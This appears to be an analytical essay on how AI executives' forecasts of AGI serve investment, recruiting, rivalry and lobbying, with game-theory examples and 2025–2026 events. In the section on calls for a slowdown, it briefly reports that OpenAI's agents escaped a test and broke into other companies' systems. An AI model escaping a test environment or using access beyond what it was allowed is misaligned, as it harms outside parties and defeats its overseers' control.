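That is a bargain only if nobody else would have bought the chips. If another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for them, Nvidia has given up the full $10 billion for the shares. Nvidia says that demand far exceeds what it can make, so in 2026 the shares' true cost is probably closer to the full $10 billion.

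Critics call these deals circular financing, a term Kress acknowledged on the call, and suspect that Nvidia is paying customers to buy its chips. The chip shortage counts against this, because a company with more customers than it can supply doesn't need to pay for more. However, Nvidia has also helped to finance some of this demand. It promises some smaller cloud companies a minimum income from their data centres, which makes lenders willing to fund them, and takes a share of any income above that minimum.

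Nvidia has also used its credit to support the laboratories. The financial research company Hudson Labs puts Nvidia's guarantees at $108.5 billion, of which $105 billion relates to a SoftBank-linked site that OpenAI will use. Nvidia will also support the credit behind nearly two gigawatts of computing for another laboratory, which Kress didn't name.

These arrangements tie Nvidia's revenue to its customers' predictions about AI. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. Nvidia expects $25 billion to $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt, depending on the generation of chips, so the commitments are worth roughly $300 billion to $480 billion. OpenAI can pay that only if its revenue keeps growing very quickly or investors continue to believe that it will.

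If they stopped believing it, OpenAI would have less money for chips, Nvidia's shares in OpenAI would lose value, and Nvidia might have to pay out on its guarantees. Kress argued that the risk is limited because Nvidia could move the chips to other customers. That would work well if one laboratory failed, but much less well if everyone became more pessimistic about AI at once, because the other customers would want fewer chips too.

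Nvidia's shares in other companies, including some that aren't AI laboratories, were worth $94 billion at the end of July 2026, up from $35 billion in January, according to its quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026). Gains on shares made up about a sixth of its pre-tax profit for those six months. Kress expected laboratories that rely on Nvidia's financial support to provide about a quarter of its business the following year.

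Nvidia's investments are poor independent evidence for what the laboratories predict, because spending by the companies it invests in adds to its own sales. Huang told investors that his only regret was not having invested more and sooner, and he may well be right about the returns.

### Why Huang rejects the fears

Huang's public statements are hard to explain if fear sells AI. Few people gained more from the rush to build data centres, yet in September 2026 he attacked the most frightening predictions. He told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, and that people who spread such fears "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). The same week, he told a conference "enough predictions" and called the predictions of doom "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

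Huang accepted that safety concerns are legitimate, but he sees safety as a job for engineers and wants governments to apply existing laws before writing new ones for AI. He also suspected that the laboratories' leaders wanted relief from laws that already apply to them.

Huang's behaviour makes more sense if we distinguish predictions of early AGI from expected demand for chips. A supplier profits when customers expect to need more computing. Predicting early AGI helps the supplier only if it leads customers to order more, and it can hurt if it also frightens governments into limiting computing.

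Suppose a chip maker will sell $500 billion of chips a year if customers expect AI to become steadily more useful. Talk of imminent and dangerous AGI would raise that to $600 billion, but it might also lead to limits that cut sales to $300 billion. The talk raises expected sales only if the chance of such limits is below one in three. The chip maker would do better still if customers believed that AGI had arrived and governments believed that it was safe, and Huang made both claims within three weeks.

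Nvidia can also predict rising demand without mentioning AGI. Huang told investors that an AI agent needs perhaps 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using AI directly, so sales can grow a lot as customers adopt agents that already exist. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $108 billion for its third quarter and then reported $115.8 billion. It also expects revenue to grow by about 70% in its next financial year. Investors can check forecasts like these within months, which they can't do with Huang's statements about AGI.

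None of this means that Huang was wrong or insincere about extinction. Someone who has spent decades building computers might see AI as another engineering problem. But nobody has evidence strong enough to justify a probability of exactly zero, and his suspicion of other people's motives applies equally to his own, because limits on computing would have reduced Nvidia's sales and the value of its shares in the laboratories.

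His denials also tell us little about timelines, because he was saying at the same time that AGI had already arrived.

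## Recruiting researchers and influencing rival laboratories

AI companies compete to hire from a very small group of researchers. Fortune (2025) cites estimates that only about 2,000 people in the world can advance the most capable language models. Both these researchers and rival companies hear executives' forecasts.

### What near AGI offers a recruit

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which will be worth more if AGI arrives soon. Suppose a large technology company offers a researcher $40 million in cash over four years. A younger company offers $8 million in cash, plus shares worth $8 million at today's price. The researcher expects the shares to rise tenfold if the younger company builds AGI within four years, and otherwise to keep their current value. If p is the chance that the company builds AGI in that time, its offer is worth 16 + 72p million dollars, ignoring tax and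 risk. This is more than the cash offer when p is above one-third.

In the earlier example, listeners raised their estimate only from 30% to 34% when an executive said "soon". That small increase would be enough to persuade this recruit to join.

Saying that AGI is near also lets AI companies present their work as historic, which few other employers can do. In August 2025 the CNBC presenter Andrew Sorkin asked Altman what the few researchers with enormous job offers knew that others didn't. Altman replied that companies were betting that these researchers "know how to discover the remaining ideas to get to superintelligence" (Fortune, 2025).

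Predicting that AGI is near also gives researchers a reason to join a laboratory now. A student who starts a five-year doctorate when AGI is three years away will miss the work that leads to it, though the doctorate would be good preparation if AGI were fifteen years away. But a near date can put some people off. A researcher who expects AI to do its own research by 2029 may expect a short career, and one who fears AGI may refuse to help build it.

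### The 2016 email

The best private evidence that an AI company's founders shaped their public conduct to attract recruits concerns openness and doesn't mention a date for AGI. On 2 January 2016, Hassabis wrote to Elon Musk, who had just co-founded OpenAI, that releasing AI openly might make it more dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to colleagues. Ilya Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". The exchange later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints it.

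OpenAI had already published Sutskever's email in March 2024, in response to Musk's lawsuit. In the main text of its post, OpenAI (2024) ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment. Reporters found those words in the full email, and TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that the company's openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic".

That conclusion goes a little too far, because Sutskever also wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. His email shows that he saw publishing research as a way to attract staff, but not that anyone at OpenAI chose a date for AGI with recruits in mind.

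In private, the founders told each other much the same thing about the historic stakes of their work as recruits heard. In September 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Altman that, if OpenAI succeeded, their negotiations would turn out to have been "the highest stakes conversation the world has seen", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

### Meta's offers and the replies

In summer 2025 Meta tried to take the lead in AI by hiring. It brought in Alexandr Wang through a $14.3 billion deal with his data company, Scale AI, and made very large offers to researchers elsewhere. Altman said that some offers included signing bonuses of $100 million. He also said that Meta had failed to win over his staff. Sternlicht (2025) pointed out in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence' effort* that this was at least partly wrong. Zuckerberg soon sent a memo naming 11 researchers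 who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Fortune, 2025).

Altman told OpenAI's researchers that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", but he also made financial arguments in the same memo. TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’* reports that he said OpenAI was reviewing pay across the company. According to TipRanks, he also said he saw "much, much more upside" in OpenAI's shares than in Meta's. Shares in a company that expects to build AGI soon are an obvious candidate for that sort of upside, but this link to timelines is an inference, because the published lines of the memo don't give a date.

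Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. He said that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and that his employees were staying anyway (OODA Loop). They may have stayed for the mission, but Anthropic's valuation rose so steeply over the following year that an employee who turned down Meta's cash and kept Anthropic shares probably also made more money by staying.

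Meta called its new unit Superintelligence Labs, so it was offering recruits both money and a chance to do historic work. That makes it hard to tell from this episode which of the two attracts researchers more.

### Where researchers went

Anthropic, whose chief executive has given some of the earliest dates for transformative AI, does well in data on staff movements. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. SignalFire's researchers said some of this was expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" (TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate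 of AI Giants is This Startup*).

These figures don't show that predicting an early date for transformative AI helps a company keep its staff. DeepMind's retention was almost as good as Anthropic's, although in 2025 Hassabis was predicting about 2030 while Amodei was talking about 2026. The figures also predate Meta's largest offers, since SignalFire published its report in May 2025.

More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 22 of them in 2025 for each one who left. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about 2 in summer 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the last twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

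Fast growth inflates Anthropic's ratio of hires to departures. Since 2022 its research staff has grown by about 152% a year, and DeepMind's by 27%. Suppose each company starts a year with 100 researchers and loses seven of them. To grow at those rates, Anthropic has to hire 159 people and DeepMind 34. Their ratios are then about 23 and 5, even though their researchers are equally likely to leave.

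Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people left because of rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. The last two reasons fit the idea that people want to be at the company that builds AGI first, but none of the employees cited an executive's forecast.

During 2026 Hassabis began to predict that AGI would arrive sooner, but DeepMind kept losing people. In June John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with him, left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Hassabis himself gave up daily control in August and became chairman. A forecast that AGI is near makes every leading laboratory more attractive, so it helps one company recruit from another only if researchers also think the recruiting company will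 build AGI first.

DeepMind's experience also supports Sutskever's assumption about openness. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish and was holding back some sensitive papers for six months so that competitors couldn't use them. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind may have lost one of its main attractions as a result, though the only evidence is that both changes happened at about the same time.

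Raising a lot of money doesn't guarantee that researchers will stay, either. In January 2026, about six months after Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion, several of its researchers left, some for OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's stock market listing may be a better test. On the first day of trading in November, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* asked whether newly rich employees would leave. If most of them still work there a year after they can sell their shares, the mission probably matters a great deal to them.

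### Could researchers see through a false claim?

A defender of the executives could argue that exaggeration is a bad way to recruit, because researchers can judge claims about AI much better than investors can. They can read the company's papers, test its models and ask former colleagues what the unreleased ones can do. An executive who tells them something they know to be false may fail to recruit them or their friends. Anyone who did join would soon see the results of training runs, and could leave if they had been misled. On this view, Anthropic's high retention suggests that its leaders say much the same things inside the company as outside.

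The argument works well for claims about existing models but less well for dates, because knowing how to train a model doesn't tell a researcher how many years remain until AGI. The company also doesn't have to convince most researchers. If three-quarters of those 2,000 specialists thought its forecast absurd, the remaining 500 would be more than enough to staff a laboratory. Those 500 would sincerely agree with the executives, own shares in the company, and repeat the forecast to later recruits, but their agreement would mostly reflect how the company had hired them.

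### Deterring a rival or provoking it

A competitive signal is a statement or act that benefits its maker by changing what a rival does, whereas advertising works by changing what customers do. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, he was advertising if he wanted businesses to buy Astra, and signalling if he wanted Anthropic or Google to change plans. Outsiders usually have to guess the speaker's intent, because the same words can serve either purpose.

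Suppose staying in the race costs a laboratory 20 and the winner's prize is worth 100. A leading company then makes a claim about AGI.

| What the rival believes | Its chance of winning | Prize | Expected winnings | Gain after paying 20 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the claim | 30% | 100 | 30 | +10 | Stay |
| The leader is far ahead | 15% | 100 | 15 | −5 | Quit |
| The leader is far ahead and the prize is bigger | 15% | 200 | 30 | +10 | Stay |

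In the last row, the rival has another reason to spend. Suppose spending an extra 10 would raise its chance of winning by eight percentage points. That increase is worth 8 if the prize is 100 and 16 if the prize is 200, so the rival would spend the extra 10 only for the larger prize.

A claim drives a rival out of the race only if it makes the rival's chance of winning seem to shrink by a larger factor than the prize seems to grow. Saying "AGI is near" makes the prize look closer and more valuable without indicating who will win, so on its own it is more likely to spur rivals on than to drive them out. Adding that nobody will be able to catch the leaders, as Anthropic did in its 2023 pitch deck, might persuade a weak rival to quit but make a strong one hurry.

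### Announcing something that doesn't exist yet

Economists have studied similar behaviour in the software industry, where companies often announce products before they exist. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) considered products that become more useful as more people use them. A company that announces such a product early can persuade some customers to wait for it instead of buying the existing one, and this can determine which product becomes the standard.

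In their model, companies announce truthfully and customers believe them. *Vaporware* (Levy 1996) adds companies that lie about their release dates. A company whose upgrade will be late can win customers by promising it early, but only while customers still expect the truth. Once they catch a false date, they trust the next one less, so lying becomes less profitable. Levy compares successful vaporware to cashing in a reputation for honesty, which speakers also do in Sobel's model.

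False announcements can keep competitors away as well. Haan (2003) showed in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* that bluffing can be an equilibrium strategy when only the company knows whether it has a new product to sell. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) modelled a related case, in which a company names an early launch date to suggest that its development costs are low. In their model, competition authorities penalise companies that miss announced dates, so an early date is risky for a company that can't meet it. An executive who gives an interviewer a date for AGI faces no comparable penalty, so rivals have less reason to take the date seriously.

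Late products were common even when companies weren't bluffing. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) cites figures from Bayus and colleagues showing that, of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, 60% took at least six months to appear and 22% took at least a year. A long delay between announcement and launch is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty.

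### Revealing results during a race

AI companies also publish research and test scores, from which rivals learn more than they do from a predicted date. *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (Lichtman, Baker and Kraus, 2000) argues that the leader in a patent race may gain from revealing results even though this helps its rivals catch up. The results show rivals how far behind they are and can also make the eventual patent less valuable, so some rivals give up. *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005) argues that published results lengthen the race by raising the standard an invention must meet to earn a patent. This effect matters less in AI, where companies aren't competing for a single patent.

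Gill's model shows why a leader might reveal good results but hide excellent ones. Suppose a follower's research has reached 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. If it pays 40 for development, its final product will be worth between 20 and 100, or 60 on average. That is a good investment if the leader has quit. If both companies finish, competition leaves each with only 60% of its product's value. The follower then expects 36, which is less than the cost of development, so it should quit.

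The leader can publish its results to show that it is still in the race, but the follower can use them to close half the gap. If the leader has reached 40, the follower moves up to 30 and expects a payoff of 39, which is still less than the 40 that continuing would cost, so it quits. If the leader has reached 80, the follower moves up to 50, expects 45 and stays. A leader at 40 may therefore want to publish, while a leader at 80 would do better not to.

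A timeline claim reveals no results that rivals could copy, but it is also poor evidence that the company is ahead, because a company that is behind could make the same claim.

Some experimental evidence suggests that revealing results discourages competitors. In a trial on the programming-contest site TopCoder, some contestants could see each other's solutions during the contest, and others only at the end. Innovation Growth Lab reports that early disclosure reduced active participants by 26% and submissions by 56%. But contestants could also reuse what they saw, so borrowing may explain some of the drop in submissions. Programming contests also have fixed prizes, whereas a leader's success might make AGI look like a bigger prize.

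*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that companies may hide their breakthroughs when the rewards for winning are too great. DeepMind's tighter publication rules fit this finding. If executives' forecasts have convinced other laboratories that the prize is enormous, the forecasts may also have made those laboratories less willing to share research.

### What AI companies did to each other

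Private emails clearly show that DeepMind provoked Musk. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won (Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*). Two years later he endorsed an email that said even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google. According to OpenAI, which published the email while Musk was suing it, he then told the company that its chance of success was zero and that he planned to build a competitor inside Tesla.

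In the example above, a laboratory with a 5% chance should stay only if the prize is worth more than 400. Musk evidently thought stopping DeepMind from winning was worth a great deal. But he was reacting to DeepMind's lead and its founders' views, and the emails don't show that a date for AGI influenced him.

In 2015 Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk told them in an email to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover any shortfall. The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. The email shows that Musk wanted OpenAI to look like a serious competitor, but it is unclear from the part OpenAI quoted whether he meant to impress rivals, recruits or donors.

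Companies' motives for timing their announcements are harder to establish. In February 2024 OpenAI unveiled Sora, its video model, on the day Google announced Gemini 1.5. That May it presented GPT-4o a day before Google's annual developer conference. Constellation Research's *The private preview plague* says that technology companies generally try to be in the news when a competitor holds its main conference. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from Google. But if the aim was to reach reporters and customers, the timing was advertising and doesn't show that OpenAI expected Google to change its research plans.

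Some observers suspect that Google benefits from sounding cautious. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told the BBC in November 2025 that there were "elements of irrationality" in the AI boom. If talk of a bubble lowered valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to sell larger stakes to raise the same money, while Google could keep paying for much of its computing from its profits.

*Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* presents an economic model in which an established company that is good at judging a market may keep quiet about its plans so that newcomers will think the market is poor.

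But the theory fits Google badly. The company has talked constantly about its AI plans, and Hassabis's forecasts are not cautious. Google's stake in Anthropic would also lose value if investors lost confidence, and Pichai said in the same interview that Google wouldn't be immune if a bubble burst. Nobody has produced an email or testimony in which Google's executives discuss using caution to deprive their rivals of funding, so the only basis for the suspicion is that Google might gain.

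## Asking governments for support, permits and lighter rules

Unlike investors and customers, a government can help an AI company by approving a power line, cutting its taxes, stopping foreign competitors from buying chips or overriding a state law. AI companies have asked the US government for all of these, and the case for each depends partly on when officials expect transformative AI to arrive.

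### What officials need to believe

| Request | Belief about timing that supports it | Belief that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| More power and faster permits | AI will need far more electricity within a few years, and for long afterwards | Demand will grow slowly enough for the usual process |
| Tax credits and loans | The country can't wait for private investors to pay | AGI is so near and so profitable that they will pay anyway |
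| Tighter limits on chip exports | A lead of a year or two will matter | AGI is decades away |
| Federal preemption of state law | State laws would slow US companies at a crucial time | AGI is near and dangerous, so states are right to act |
| Licences for advanced AI | Dangerous AI is close enough to need rules now | AGI is far off, so rules can wait |

Predicting that AGI is near can weaken a company's case for public money. If AGI will be worth trillions of dollars within three years, private investors should be eager to pay for data centres without government help. A company that wants a tax credit therefore has to argue that the country would gain something the company's shareholders wouldn't, such as victory in a race against China.

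Limits on chip exports make the most sense if AGI is near. Suppose they hold Chinese companies back by two years. That delay could decide who builds AGI first if it is three years away. If AGI is twenty years away, China has time to make its own chips, and the limits may encourage it to do so.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Companies usually stress the race to develop AI when they want preemption and the danger of AI when they want licensing. Altman stressed the danger in May 2023, when he asked a Senate committee for an agency to license the most capable models.

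Licences can also protect established companies. Suppose one costs $50 million a year in testing and legal work. Anthropic's customers paid it more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would spend about 0.1% of its revenue. A startup with annual revenue of $100 million would spend half of it. Lawmakers can exempt small companies that build weaker models, as Altman suggested, but that doesn't help a small company trying to catch the leaders.

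### Anthropic's 50 gigawatts

In early 2025 the White House science office collected ideas for a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) wrote in its 6 March submission that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It described systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment.

Anthropic worded this forecast differently in different places. In the introduction to the submission, it said flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In a summary on its website, it said that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The summary cited Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay gave 2026 only as the earliest possible date.

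The difference in wording matters to an official who has to decide how many power stations the country needs by 2027. But it may have come from careless editing, since Anthropic used the more cautious wording in the document officials were most likely to read.

Anthropic predicted that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. It asked the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by that year, with faster permits and approvals for transmission lines. That would give the AI industry, in under three years, about as much new capacity as the entire US added in 2024 (51 gigawatts, by OpenAI's count).

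The request would be much less urgent if powerful AI weren't expected until 2040, but it depends more directly on how much electricity AI companies will use. Anthropic can forecast electricity use much better than it can forecast when powerful AI will arrive, and the industry might need 50 gigawatts even if its models fell short of powerful AI.

Several of the other requests would have helped Anthropic's business:

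- The government should stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, where competitors such as DeepSeek could use it.
- It should consider lowering the number of advanced chips that many other countries could buy without a licence. The limit was 1,700, or about $40 million worth.
- Federal agencies should identify every task in which staff process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. Anthropic sells AI that does much of this work.

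Anthropic also asked the government to learn to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. It said that companies should have to run such tests if there was evidence of critical risks, a requirement that could cost Anthropic money.

The White House published its AI Action Plan that July. Anthropic said many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, and praised the parts on infrastructure and federal use of AI. It still wanted strict export controls and transparency rules. The overlap doesn't show that the forecast persuaded officials, who may have agreed with the requests that matched their existing plans. Anthropic itself had commended the administration for making energy a priority from its first day.

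### OpenAI and the race to 2030

OpenAI asked for more than Anthropic did, and gave no date for AGI. In its submission of 13 March 2025, its policy chief, Lehane (2025), wrote that the American AI industry was approaching AGI. The only deadline he gave was 2030, the year by which he said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States. That is safer for OpenAI than forecasting when AGI will arrive, because the argument about China still holds if AGI doesn't arrive until 2035.

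Nearly every request relied on the race with China. Lehane wanted the government to protect companies' ability to train models on copyrighted work, and warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones couldn't. He also wanted easier chip exports to friendly countries, so that they would build on American technology instead of Chinese. OpenAI also wanted to keep strict controls on exports to China, but Anthropic, which gave an early date for transformative AI, put more emphasis on keeping chips from rivals. OpenAI's plan to win foreign customers makes more sense if the competition will last for many years.

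OpenAI's most disputed request was for federal preemption of state AI laws. Lehane complained of 781 AI bills in state legislatures and proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief. The protection he described covered state rules on the security of the most advanced models, and he noted that preemption would need an act of Congress. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) overstated this proposal by saying that preemption could eliminate the bills instantly. The broader reading is understandable, because Lehane had also mentioned relief from all 781 bills.

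Fortune (2025) pointed out that Altman had often begged for regulation before OpenAI asked for protection from it. Someone can want regulation and still prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones, but Altman asked for compulsory licences in 2023, and in 2025 OpenAI offered only voluntary cooperation. Executives who forecast that AGI is near can evidently ask for stricter or looser rules, depending on whether they stress the danger of AGI or the race to build it, and perhaps on who is president.

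### Tax credits and the "backstop"

On 27 October 2025 Lehane (2025) wrote to the science office again. He asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, AI data centres and parts for the electricity grid. He also wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, about twice what the country added in 2024, when China added 429 gigawatts. He again cited China's 2030 goal and gave no date for AGI.

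Congress had raised the tax credit to 35% that summer, and OpenAI put planned investment in its Stargate sites at more than $400 billion over three years. If all of that had qualified, the credit would have been worth more than $140 billion. Much of this would have gone to partners that own the buildings and equipment, but OpenAI could have gained through lower rents.

Nine days later OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a government "backstop" could help finance AI chips. A backstop is a promise to cover lenders' losses if the borrower can't pay. Taxpayers take on the risk, so lenders can charge less interest. If the rate on $100 billion of loans fell from 9% to 6%, the borrower would save $3 billion a year. Critics accused OpenAI of arranging a bailout in advance. Late the same day Friar said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop, and on 6 November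 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Altman said the company didn't have or want government guarantees for its data centres and had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories.

The October letter mostly supports Altman's denial, because Lehane had requested loan guarantees for manufacturers. The March submission fits the denial less well. In a passage about the cost of data centres, Lehane had supported "government offtake and guarantees" as a way to bring in capital (offtake is a promise to buy what a project produces). He presented this as an idea the administration had already proposed, and he didn't ask for a guarantee for OpenAI by name. Still, OpenAI had supported guarantees for the kind of project that Altman now said should not get them.

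A request for a backstop is weak evidence that executives privately doubt their own forecasts. Lenders may doubt a forecast even when the borrower is certain of it, and a certain borrower would still like a cheaper loan.

### The Fifth Generation

American researchers had already used fear of a foreign rival to argue for AI funding in the 1980s. Japan began its Fifth Generation computing project in 1982. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped found companies that sold AI, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They warned that Japan could come to dominate computing and urged a large American response. That same year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Strategic Computing, a programme that spent about $1 billion over ten years. Its supporters cited the Japanese project when arguing for the funding.

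Critics have since accused American researchers of overstating the threat to win funds. Japan's project largely failed, so the warnings did overstate the danger. It is harder to show that the researchers knew this at the time, because Japanese companies had recently taken much of the memory chip market from American ones, and the Japanese government had itself announced the project's aims.

There was better evidence for a Chinese threat in 2025 than for a Japanese one in 1983. Japan had a plan, whereas DeepSeek had already released a strong model, though Lehane judged it no better than several American ones. But the 2030 deadline was China's ambition, as the Fifth Generation had been Japan's, and a government's ambition is poor evidence of what its engineers will achieve. DARPA had spent most of its money by the time the Japanese project had clearly failed.

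### What Hassabis told Axios

Executives rarely say in public that they choose their words to influence governments, but some reports claim that Hassabis said so in May 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' *DeepMind CEO Moves AGI Target to 2029* says he acknowledged that AI executives, including himself, deliberately use their forecasts to put pressure on policymakers.

He said much less than that in the interview, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). A week earlier he had told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", meaning extremely rapid technological change. He told Axios that he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare more urgently, and that this was "partly why I use some of the terms I used", which were "a little bit provocative". He was explaining his wording rather than his forecast dates, and he didn't mention other executives' forecasts.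 Axios reports that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, saw 2029 as possible, and based this on growing confidence in the industry's technical path.

Hassabis had also told Semafor that Google debated the line beforehand and that he wanted to be "authentic" about his views on AGI. He may have believed the line and also chosen it for its effect, as people often do. His admission shows that he considers how officials will react when he talks about AGI. That is a reason to check whether the same concern affects the dates he predicts for AGI, though he didn't say it does.

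### Do near dates invite regulation?

Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to the defenders' argument that saying transformative AI is near invites regulation. The company told investors that its views on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It said that officials might investigate it, treat it worse in government contracts or make visa decisions that hurt its staff, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It expects to keep speaking out anyway.

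Anthropic's lawyers had reason to list even remote risks, but some of those they listed had already happened by October 2026. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

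This was a serious loss, but it was unrelated to any prediction of when AGI would arrive. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because those purposes could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. An executive who thought AGI was fifty years away could have refused for the same reason.

The government's other actions are harder to trace to a single cause. In June 2026, days after Anthropic reported that AI might soon build its own successors, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the department cited national security without defining the concern. The report, the models themselves or both may have alarmed officials. On 7 April, Anthropic had revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos could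 find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that this jolted the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. Few lawmakers would ban something they thought was a century away, so executives who say that superintelligence is near help make such a bill seem necessary.

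The objection that predicting near dates invites regulation is therefore partly right. Anthropic gave the White House a near date in 2025 and suffered no obvious penalty. Officials intervened once its models became powerful enough to worry them. An executive who forecasts AGI while the models are still weak can benefit from the forecast years before the government reacts.

### Calls for a slowdown

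In June 2026 both leading companies asked for a way to slow down the technology they were building:

- On 1 June Anthropic announced that it had submitted a draft prospectus.
- On 3 June OpenAI published OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a federal framework that would build on state safety laws. Fifteen months earlier it had asked for protection from such laws.
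- On 4 June Anthropic wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Scientific American reported. It said that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code.
- The following Monday Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could coordinate a slowdown when needed (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

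OpenAI and Anthropic both released their most powerful models yet and filed confidential paperwork to go public within about the same two weeks, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026).

One reading is that the companies were sincerely worried. On this view they kept racing because neither could safely stop alone. Fortune (2026) described this reasoning in July, after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into other companies' systems. The laboratories wanted the government to verify any slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. A simple example shows why, with higher numbers being better for the company:

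| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

The company does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. If the rival faces the same choice, both race and each gets a payoff of 1, though each would get 3 if someone made them both slow down. A worried company would therefore launch new models while asking for a binding rule.

According to The Rundown AI (2026), OpenAI reported on 26 August that it had paused some of its training and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. This is hard to explain as salesmanship, because a company that delays its own models while others carry on risks the worst outcome in the table. However, OpenAI also had to reassure customers and officials after the July break-in, and it launched Astra eight days after reporting the pause. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI took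 the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that it would accept losing much of its position to a rival.

A sceptic could say the companies wanted rules that would hold back their rivals, since a pause would let OpenAI and Anthropic keep selling their existing models while newcomers couldn't train better ones. This explains why they wanted a rule that covered everyone, but not why they would ask for limits on their own growth just before selling shares to investors who were paying for that growth.

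Perhaps investors didn't expect a pause. If they saw a 2% chance that Anthropic's appeal would lead to one, and thought a pause would halve the company's value, the appeal would lower its $965 billion valuation by about $10 billion, or 1%. The company would still gain if the accompanying news that AI might soon build its own successors raised the valuation by more than that. Nobody has measured either effect, so this shows only that a company can call for a pause without acting against its own interest, unless officials seem likely to agree.

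*AGI Hype* offers another sceptical explanation, that talk of AGI distracts lawmakers from present-day AI. The post recognises that fear often increases support for regulation, but argues that governments end up neglecting safety because they see AGI as an asset in an arms race. This fits OpenAI's March 2025 request on copyright, which cited the race with China to argue against limits on training data.

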